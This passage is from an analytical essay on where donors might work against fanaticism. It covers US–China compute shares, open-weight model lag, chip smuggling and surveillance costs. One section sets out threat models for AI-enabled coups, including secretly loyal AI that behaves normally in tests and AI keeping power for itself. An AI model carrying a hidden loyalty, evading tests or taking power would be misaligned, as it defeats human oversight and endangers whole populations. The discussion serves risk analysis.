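Nobody knows the right value of d, and the result depends heavily on it. Fanatics with 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. But if harm grows in proportion to resources, they would do only 1% of the harm that fanatics who controlled all of it could do, so d is 0.01. The third country's S is then only 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, an eighth of the American figure. In that case, the scale of the suffering alone is not a decisive reason to care about small powers.

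d would be higher if the number of enemies limited the harm, and not the resources available. A ruler who wanted to torment every living member of a hated group might need very little of the universe to do it. However, Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to be unusually hard to satisfy and to want everything arranged as their ideology demands. If so, harm would keep growing with resources, and d would stay low for small powers.

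p and q also depend on each other, because a country with a decisive lead could keep all others from getting powerful AI. In the invented figures, the United States and China have a combined 95% chance of controlling decisive AI, so setting q at 0.3 for the third country means assuming that the winner would often let others have powerful AI. Someone who expects several powers to last should also lower p for the United States.

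Suppose there is only about a 25% chance that anyone gets a decisive lead. Then p might be 0.2 for the United States and 0.0005 for the third country. In the other 75% of cases, the United States would still be a very strong power, with a d of perhaps 0.4, so its w would be 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. The third country's q would stay at 0.3 and its d at 0.1.

| Invented scenario | S for the United States | S for the third country |
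|---|---|---|
| Only a decisive lead counts | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Late adopters count, with d = 0.01 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Late adopters count, with d = 0.1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A decisive lead is unlikely | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The third country leads in the last row because the American figure falls while the third country's hardly changes. But all the third country's figures assume that a million dollars achieves five times as much there as in the United States. If a million dollars achieved the same in both countries, S for the third country would be a fifth as large in every row, and the United States would lead throughout.

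### Influence across borders

Even with late adopters included, the formula treats each country separately. But a change in fanaticism in one country can affect another, an effect known as spillover. At communism's peak, over a third of humanity lived under communist governments. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State.

The case for working in more countries is stronger if dangerous ideas spill over from them into the countries that build AI. Exiles, preachers or websites might carry an ideology there. An attack by foreign militants might also frighten voters there into supporting extremists of their own. Even a slight effect could be worth preventing, because a country that builds AI has such a large chance of controlling decisive AI.

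If ideas mostly flow outwards from the countries that build frontier AI, spillover is instead a reason to focus on those countries. American films, churches and social media companies reach much of the world, so a donor who helped to calm politics in the United States might also reduce fanaticism in many other countries.

Successful work in one country can also harm another, since a government that drives out its militants may push them into a neighbouring one. A donor choosing between countries would need to know which way a particular ideology spreads and how strongly.

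### Indonesia, 1965–66

In an online reply to Althaus and colleagues, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology wrote that Western powers encouraged and provided intelligence support for the anti-communist purges that killed between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. At the time, the United States was presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. The student argued that mainstream ideologies that seem reasonable can also be dangerous, so anyone studying long-term risks should examine dominant liberal ideas as well as extremist ones.

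One co-author agreed that the massacres were among the worst atrocities of the twentieth century and that the United States bore substantial responsibility. But the co-author blamed fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means, and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their own principles. Another reader objected that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in much the same way. The co-author replied that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and that a free press, courts and elections can later expose and correct abuses, whereas Marxism-Leninism concentrates power in a single party by design.

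The distinction between the two systems is fair, but the American safeguards did not prevent the killings. Democratic institutions tend to protect a country's own citizens better than they protect foreigners.

The student's objection and the co-author's reply both favour working in powerful countries. On the student's view, mainstream ideas in Washington can contribute to mass killing on the other side of the world, while on the co-author's, fanatical ideas had gained influence in Washington. Both views give donors a reason to pay attention to American foreign policy, which is a different target from hostility between the parties at home, and to doubt that strengthening liberal democracies is enough. Still, foreign support could do little without local people willing to kill, and some of the killers later cheerfully re-enacted their murders for the documentary *The Act of Killing*. Work in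 Indonesia might have saved lives too.

### Hedging

A donor who ranks the United States first could still have good reason to fund work elsewhere. The simplest reason is diminishing returns, since the best projects in a country get funded early and later money goes to weaker ones.

Suppose donors have $100 million to divide between the United States and the third country. The first $1 million spent in the United States lowers the total risk, weighted by harm, by 4.0 in a million, and the first $1 million spent in the third country lowers it by 3.2 in a million. In each country, the benefit of another $1 million falls by 1% of its starting value for every $1 million already spent there. Spending everything in the United States would lower the risk by about 200 in a million. The best split, about $56 million for the United States and $44 million for the third country, would lower it by about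 271 in a million. If late adopters don't count, the first $1 million in the third country lowers the risk by only 0.2 in a million, and the best split would give that country about $5 million.

This reasoning applies to all donors' money taken together. A donor with a single million has little need to divide it, and should give it where it would do the most good given what others already fund. That may not be in the United States, even if the United States deserves the largest share of the total.

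Uncertainty about p is a fairly weak reason in itself to spread money, because S rises in direct proportion to p. A donor who thinks the American p is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95 gets the same average result as one who is sure it is 0.8. Uncertainty matters more if donors expect to learn more over time. Small grants now could train researchers and build contacts in several countries, and donors could later expand the work wherever AI turned out to be developing. Some donors would also accept a slightly worse average result to avoid the risk of putting all their money in the wrong place.

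But working in a new country takes people who know its languages and politics, and a small grant made without them may achieve nothing or do harm. Hedging is also less useful if timelines are short, because donors would have little time to act on what they learned. A serious programme in two or three more countries would probably be a better hedge than small grants in thirty.

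## Where frontier AI is built and who controls it

Invented values of p, such as 0.80 for the United States and 0.15 for China, are based on the assumption that AI is controlled from two countries. Nobody can measure p, but researchers have estimated who has compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run AI. These estimates can disagree because chips can be in one country while their owner, their user and the developer of the best models are in others. For example, an American company could own chips in Abu Dhabi and rent them to a French company that runs a Chinese model on them.

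In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where production takes place. They link Swiss companies to nine parts of the chain, but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one part and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov note that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting production is enough to establish that a government has control.

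### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (*Geopolitics of AI*). The estimate combines customs records with figures for the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips cross a border before anyone uses them.

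The American share of new compute was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. China received 18% of chips by number over the whole period, but its chips were weaker on average.

An older Epoch estimate gives the United States about 75% and China 15% as of May 2025. It comes from a list of large clusters, groups of chips that work together, which researchers compiled from public information and described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The list covers the clusters running at one date, while the customs estimate adds up everything supplied over four and a half years, including chips in unannounced clusters.

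The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in the cluster list as lower bounds because China discloses little. The list still gives China a larger share than the newer estimate does. This is possible because the list also misses compute in other countries, so it can understate China's total and still overstate its share. The customs estimate is also imperfect, because smuggled chips may be counted in the wrong country or not at all.

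### Who owns them and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI derives these figures from chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The 71% includes these companies' chips abroad and excludes other owners' chips in the United States. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

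The Gulf states host chips that foreigners own or use. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI very roughly estimated that by 2030 the campus could hold as much compute as 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is about as much compute as companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, was to build the campus and run it with American partners. Epoch lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of one part, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, and OpenAI as its user.

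Counting by location would credit Stargate UAE to the Emirates, although an American company would decide what to run on it. Location could matter more in a crisis, because the Emirati government could cut off the electricity or seize the building, perhaps with copies of OpenAI's models inside. It would still need American companies to supply new chips. The campus may end up smaller than planned, and Epoch warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

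Even in the United States, the leading developers often rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the ones they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or 10–15% of the compute then running worldwide. Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the AI labs inside Google and Meta were the five best-resourced developers, and together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to systems that choose which adverts and posts people see.

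That share could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch offers this as a simple illustration, and that growth depends on chip factories and investors keeping up.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but the customs and ownership estimates don't include these in China's total. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds them to the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or made at home, for a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, or around 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

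A second analysis, by ChinaTalk, started from how much compute Chinese users need and reached almost the same total, but this is weak confirmation because the total depends heavily on how many chips are assumed to be in use. ChinaTalk estimated that users need about 558,000 H100s and assumed that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any time. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were busy and 1.9 million if 30% were, and ChinaTalk considers both plausible.

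### Who makes the leading models

In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, are spending heavily to compete. China's main developers include the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and the start-ups DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) also lists Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

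Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's database to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports that Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and 5 from South Korea.

| Measure | United States | China |
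|---|---|---|
| Location of compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Location of known large clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of compute, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Use of compute, including rented chips abroad | no comparable estimate | about 14% |
| Notable new models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are only about six months behind, and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute. A country's share of compute is therefore a poor estimate of p. If developers can nearly match the best models with a fraction of the compute, China's chance is better than its 5% or 10% share suggests. But a small lead in models could still become decisive if AI speeds up AI research, and the country with more chips could run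 many more copies of its models.

Much of China's success also depends on foreign hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site. Zhipu was the only notable developer whose documents mentioned training on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Other developers may train on Huawei chips without disclosing it, and many news reports name DeepSeek as one of them.

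### Huawei and the outlook to 2031

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also far weaker. Its most powerful one has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 chips against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. These figures use the chips' specified performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

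Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running at full speed. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

For now, China is mainly short of chips, while electricity could limit American growth. Heffernan argues in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that energy will decide the AI contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China can compensate for weak chips by running more of them, but it has to get the chips first. Heffernan estimates that even at the end of 2026, Huawei's whole output since 2025 will fill at most about a tenth of China's data-centre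 capacity.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that in 2031 the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. It draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The forecast assumes China's 15% share, in line with that group's forthcoming work, and calculates the American share by subtracting the other regions' shares from the total.

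The forecast measures compute by electricity use, which exaggerates China's share because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. China now has 11.5% of the world total by electricity but only about 5% by performance. If that gap in efficiency persisted, a 15% share by electricity would be 6 or 7% by performance. The forecast also mixes ownership with location. Its starting figure for China comes from data on who owns chips, while its figures for Europe and the Gulf come from where companies plan to build. The planned sites outside the United States, China and Europe include a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates and 3-gigawatt campuses in India and South Korea, and some of these sites may never open.

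Still, the American lead is large enough to remain despite these problems. Even in a version of the scenario where Europe triples its share to 15%, the United States keeps about 60%. On these numbers, the two-country premise is strong for the United States until about 2031. For China, the premise depends less on its own chips than on how far its developers can get with little compute and how many foreign chips they can buy or rent.

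### Countries that can block AI without building it

American companies design most leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the memory. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, one of three critical inputs that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* tracks. TSMC has started production in the United States, but its expertise remains concentrated in Taiwan.

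Chip factories in turn rely on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and does not ship them to China. Epoch expects that without them, China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, will be unable to match the density of TSMC's chips until at least the end of the decade. SMIC also loses far more chips to defects. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of the chips from one of its advanced processes work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

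Taiwan and the Netherlands can therefore delay other countries by stopping exports, but they cannot control what people do with the chips and models they already have. Neither government can act freely, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American protection. Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) describes how rules made in Washington, The Hague and Beijing together shape what a Taiwanese factory can build. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

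If fanatics took over the Netherlands, they would not gain frontier AI, so the Dutch p would stay close to zero. But Dutch decisions affect the p of other countries, above all China and any fanatical regime that tried to make its own advanced chips. A donor might want the Dutch government to keep refusing to supply such regimes, which has little to do with how many Dutch people are fanatics.

### Whose values count inside a builder country

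Saying that the United States controls an AI system does not specify which Americans control it. Voters, officials, company leaders and staff all have some influence, and their values can differ widely.

Voters choose the people who write the rules, but only every few years and usually with other issues in mind. Officials can act much faster. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China, a decision McGuire criticises in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In November 2026 the government restricted China's access to data centres abroad, as Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground*. American officials have less say over what companies train their models to do, although a government that treated AI as a matter of national security could demand much more.

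In China the government has more direct ways to overrule companies. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer*, the chips it assigns to China belong to companies based there, not to the government, but this gives the companies little protection from state intervention. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma publicly criticised regulators, they stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, the financial technology company he founded, two days before trading was due to begin.

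The leaders of AI companies decide what their models will refuse to do and who can use the newest ones. However, some of these companies depend on others for compute. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. A cloud company could cripple a developer by cutting off its compute, which gives cloud executives some power over the developer's leaders.

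Staff can also resist company decisions. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees objected. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Their pressure helped to keep one man in charge. AI researchers also differ from the general public of the country where they work. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, so a survey of ordinary Americans is weak evidence about the people in an American lab.

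### How a small group could take control

The influence of staff, soldiers and officials depends on leaders needing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to an AI-enabled coup that would remove that need: personally loyal robots, secretly loyal AI systems and exclusive use of the best AI. Each route would suit different people.

Robots loyal to one person suit someone who already holds high office, because introducing them takes formal authority over the army and the civil service. A president might introduce them openly, arguing that machines are cheaper or fight better. The president could then order them to arrest the legislature, which robots built to obey the law would refuse to do.

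Only the people who build AI are well placed to give it a secret loyalty. Such a system would behave normally in tests and serve the plotter only once it held enough power. Planting a secret loyalty today would be risky because many engineers work on each model and one might notice. As AI takes over their work, fewer people would be able to find the loyalty.

Plotters who kept the best AI for themselves would not at first need command of the army or AI with a hidden loyalty to them, but they would need a big lead over other companies at home and abroad. Several competing developers in one country, such as the United States, would make this harder, but a count by country would group them together.

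These routes could combine, for instance if a president and a company's chief executive worked together. All of them remain predictions about AI that outperforms the best human experts. A plotter would have to trust the AI with enough power to take over a country, and the AI might keep that power for itself. Other people would also have capable AI and could use it to look for plots.

If the predictions are roughly right, few people could attempt such a takeover. Suppose they are ten senior people at each of a dozen developers and a hundred officials and officers in each of the two governments, or 320 people in total. If each independently has a 1% chance of being a fanatic, the chance that at least one is a fanatic is 1 − 0.99³²⁰, or about 96%. Halving the rate of fanaticism would reduce this only to about 80%.

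The risk is far lower if nobody can act alone. If the same 320 people are divided into 32 groups of ten, and a takeover requires three fanatics in one group, the chance that at least one group contains three is about 0.4% at a fanaticism rate of 1%. Halving the rate cuts that chance to about 0.05%. Requiring several people's consent for important decisions could therefore reduce the risk far more than a modest fall in fanaticism would. Real groups are less safe than this because fanatics recruit and promote each other, but most fanatics in such positions would never attempt a takeover, and most attempts might fail.

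National averages of fanaticism are a poor guide to how fanatical these 320 people are, since they are nothing like a random sample. Long careers and background checks may screen out some fanatics, but competition for power may favour ruthless people, and a fanatical leader can fill a government with believers. A fanatic could therefore hold a powerful office even in a country with few fanatics overall.

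Public opinion matters more where fanatics could win power through elections, since voters choose the president, who commands the army and appoints senior officials. It also matters as long as governments still need millions of people to cooperate. In China, the selection of senior Party officials matters more than public opinion.

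## How fast AI capabilities spread and whether arriving late matters

A president or chief executive who controls the world's best AI has less power over other countries if those countries soon have AI that is just as good. The capability lag is the time between when the first system reaches a level of ability and when another actor gets access to that level. For models that anyone can download, recent estimates of the lag mostly fall between two and ten months. Whether that gives the leader enough time depends on what the leader does with it and what the latecomer wants AI for.

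### How AI leaves its builders

The quickest way to get frontier AI is to pay for access. A customer can use a new model over the internet on the day its developer releases it. But the model stays on computers the developer owns or rents, and the developer can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. A fanatical government whose secret police relied on an American company's service could lose access overnight.

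Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 and cannot take them back. Anyone with enough chips can run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Companies have business reasons for publishing weights. Releasing those of an earlier model, Kimi K3, could spread it far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American rivals, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

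Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers. Eight had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of those (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026). So a government in Nigeria or Pakistan can download AI that is only months behind the best without having an AI industry. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects countries that want their own national AI to start this way. That wouldn't make them builder countries, because they would still depend on a foreign company for the next model, and the models they downloaded might carry foreign political values.

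Developers can also imitate each other through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Anthropic's Claude models was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, but nowhere near all of it. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind frontier models at hacking in a British test, and suggests that this and its weak mathematics could be signs of distillation. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less useful, because models now learn more from practising tasks and less from copying a better model.

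Latecomers also tend to need less compute than pioneers. Epoch AI scores models on an index of general ability that combines many standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running it for huge numbers of users. If the United States banned powerful open-weight models, some other country would eventually train and publish them.

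A trained model is a set of files, so someone who stole a copy would have all its capabilities without training anything, perhaps before the developer had released the model. Published estimates of the lag don't cover stolen models.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. This method favors open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for measurement error. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap would have been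 six months.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, found a longer lag. It set target scores on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to reach each target after a closed model had. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. The current lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

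The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily on public test questions or very similar tasks. But some of the private results may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this access may have helped its models.

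The lag also depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. The tests are better evidence than his estimate because his company competes with Chinese developers.

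*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag for open-weight models, using an index designed to compare models over time. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

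These figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, not how long open models will take to match today's leader. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 368.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. In the LessWrong analysis, it was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Figures in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, suggest that it is shrinking. Measured by the length of task models can complete, the report puts open models 4.4 months behind. It calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems unlikely given the private tests.

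On difficult or unfamiliar work, open models probably lag by roughly six to ten months rather than three or four, judging by the private and hacking tests. Good scores can also hide practical weaknesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, despite the excitement about it, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. For simpler work, such as picking out messages that criticise the government, the exact lag hardly matters because open models have been good enough for some time.

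### A downloaded model still needs chips

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but Mozilla's recommended setup for running the model uses at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes such models as open but not runnable by most people who have them. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But smaller models improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware were a year or less behind the frontier.

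A government needs far fewer chips to monitor its citizens with AI than to keep up with the leading developers. If 50 million citizens each write 2,000 words a day, reading everything they write means processing 100 billion words a day, or about 1.2 million a second. If a group of 64 chips can process 100,000 words a second, the government needs 12 groups, or fewer than 800 chips. If the chips were ten times slower, it would need about 7,400. These speeds are assumptions, but either total is tiny compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Keeping up with the leading developers would take hundreds of thousands of chips or more, because research requires many large experiments as well as the final training run.

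Smugglers have brought many advanced chips into China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China received 660,000 H100-equivalents this way through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

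Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the cases described in criminal charges and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. Epoch also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. Both calculations rely on guesses, especially about how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch assumed that they detect between 10% and 80% of it. Trade records give some independent support. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

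A smaller country would find it harder to copy China's whole smuggling trade, which depends on dozens of dealers and wealthy buyers, but it may not need to. One case on Epoch's list involved about 10,000 H100s, more than enough for the surveillance system in the example, even at the slower speed. Many governments could also buy that many chips legally. Chip controls are therefore more likely to stop a fanatical regime from competing with the leaders in AI than from monitoring its own people.

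### Whether the lag will grow

The lag could grow if AI speeds up the leaders' research more than their followers'. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

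The finding covers one company, and METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. But the acceleration could continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Suppose a follower starts four months behind a leader whose research then doubles in speed. The table shows where they would be a year later and measures the gap in ability in months of progress at the old speed.

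| Follower's speed | Lag after one year | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 16 months of old progress |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 months | 10 months of old progress |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months of old progress |

If the leader and the follower both double their speed, the lag halves but the gap in ability stays the same, because each month now contains twice as much progress. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower speeds up by half, the lag grows by only a month while the gap in ability more than doubles. So a steady or shrinking lag doesn't mean that followers are catching up in ability. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3. He estimates that it is about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but at a time when each month brings more progress.

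Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they download. But they have fewer chips to run it on, and their best model is older. Anthropic is also trying not to help them. It removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

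Leading companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for months. When METR published its report, Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when these models are included. If a developer trains a model in July and releases it in October, and an open model matches it in January, the lag appears to be three months but is really six. Until the release, only the developer, and perhaps its government, can use the better model.

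Other changes point towards a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) suggests that the lag could reach nine months. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because of recent American limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad. American developers have also made their models harder to imitate, partly by hiding the reasoning behind answers. Chinese companies may also release fewer model weights. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, kept its large Qwen 4 model closed, and Interconnects expects some Chinese developers to run into funding problems.

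Some evidence points against a longer lag. Interconnects describes it as surprising that closed models didn't pull further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given how much more compute their developers had. American companies might also choose to slow down, which would shrink the lag if Chinese companies did not. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, 2026). A longer lag still seems somewhat more likely at the frontier, but AI good enough for surveillance and propaganda will keep spreading either way.

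### When arriving late is harmless

A follower poses little long-term danger if the leader gains a decisive lead, and uses it, before the follower gets AI of the same level. Suppose the follower is eight months behind. If the leader needs three months to design weapons and cyber tools that could disarm every rival, and three more to build and deploy them, it is ready two months before the follower catches up. But if building and deploying them takes a year, the follower catches up seven months before the leader is ready, and can use its AI to hide weapons, protect its networks or threaten retaliation.

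The follower might still lose, because the leader's AI will have kept improving. The outcome depends largely on whether the leader can use its advantage through software alone, where AI can do months of work very quickly, or needs new factories, which take time to build even with excellent plans. If the follower is six to ten months behind, a leader that needed new factories would probably be too late, but one that could disable its rivals' weapons by hacking their computers might not be.

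The leader also has to be willing to act. It might demand that other countries accept inspections, or it might take control of their AI chips. If it does neither, the follower can still acquire dangerous AI, however large the lead is. Voters may oppose intervention, so a democratic leader could leave in place a fanatical follower that a ruthless leader would remove.

A country that trails the leader in AI can be dangerous without threatening the leader if it can do irreversible harm at home before anyone intervenes. The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in the less than four years they held power before Vietnam invaded. A regime with AI could identify its opponents within days, so an intervention would have to come much sooner to save them. The same regime might later create digital minds and make them suffer. Its chips would limit how many it could create, which is one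 reason why a model's weights alone are not enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

A follower that can deter intervention has much more time. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had nuclear weapons, and that threat helped dissuade the United States from bombing its reactor in 1994. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no one has tried to remove its government by force since. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with NATO air support. Iran had no nuclear weapon when the United States and Israel killed its supreme leader in 2026.

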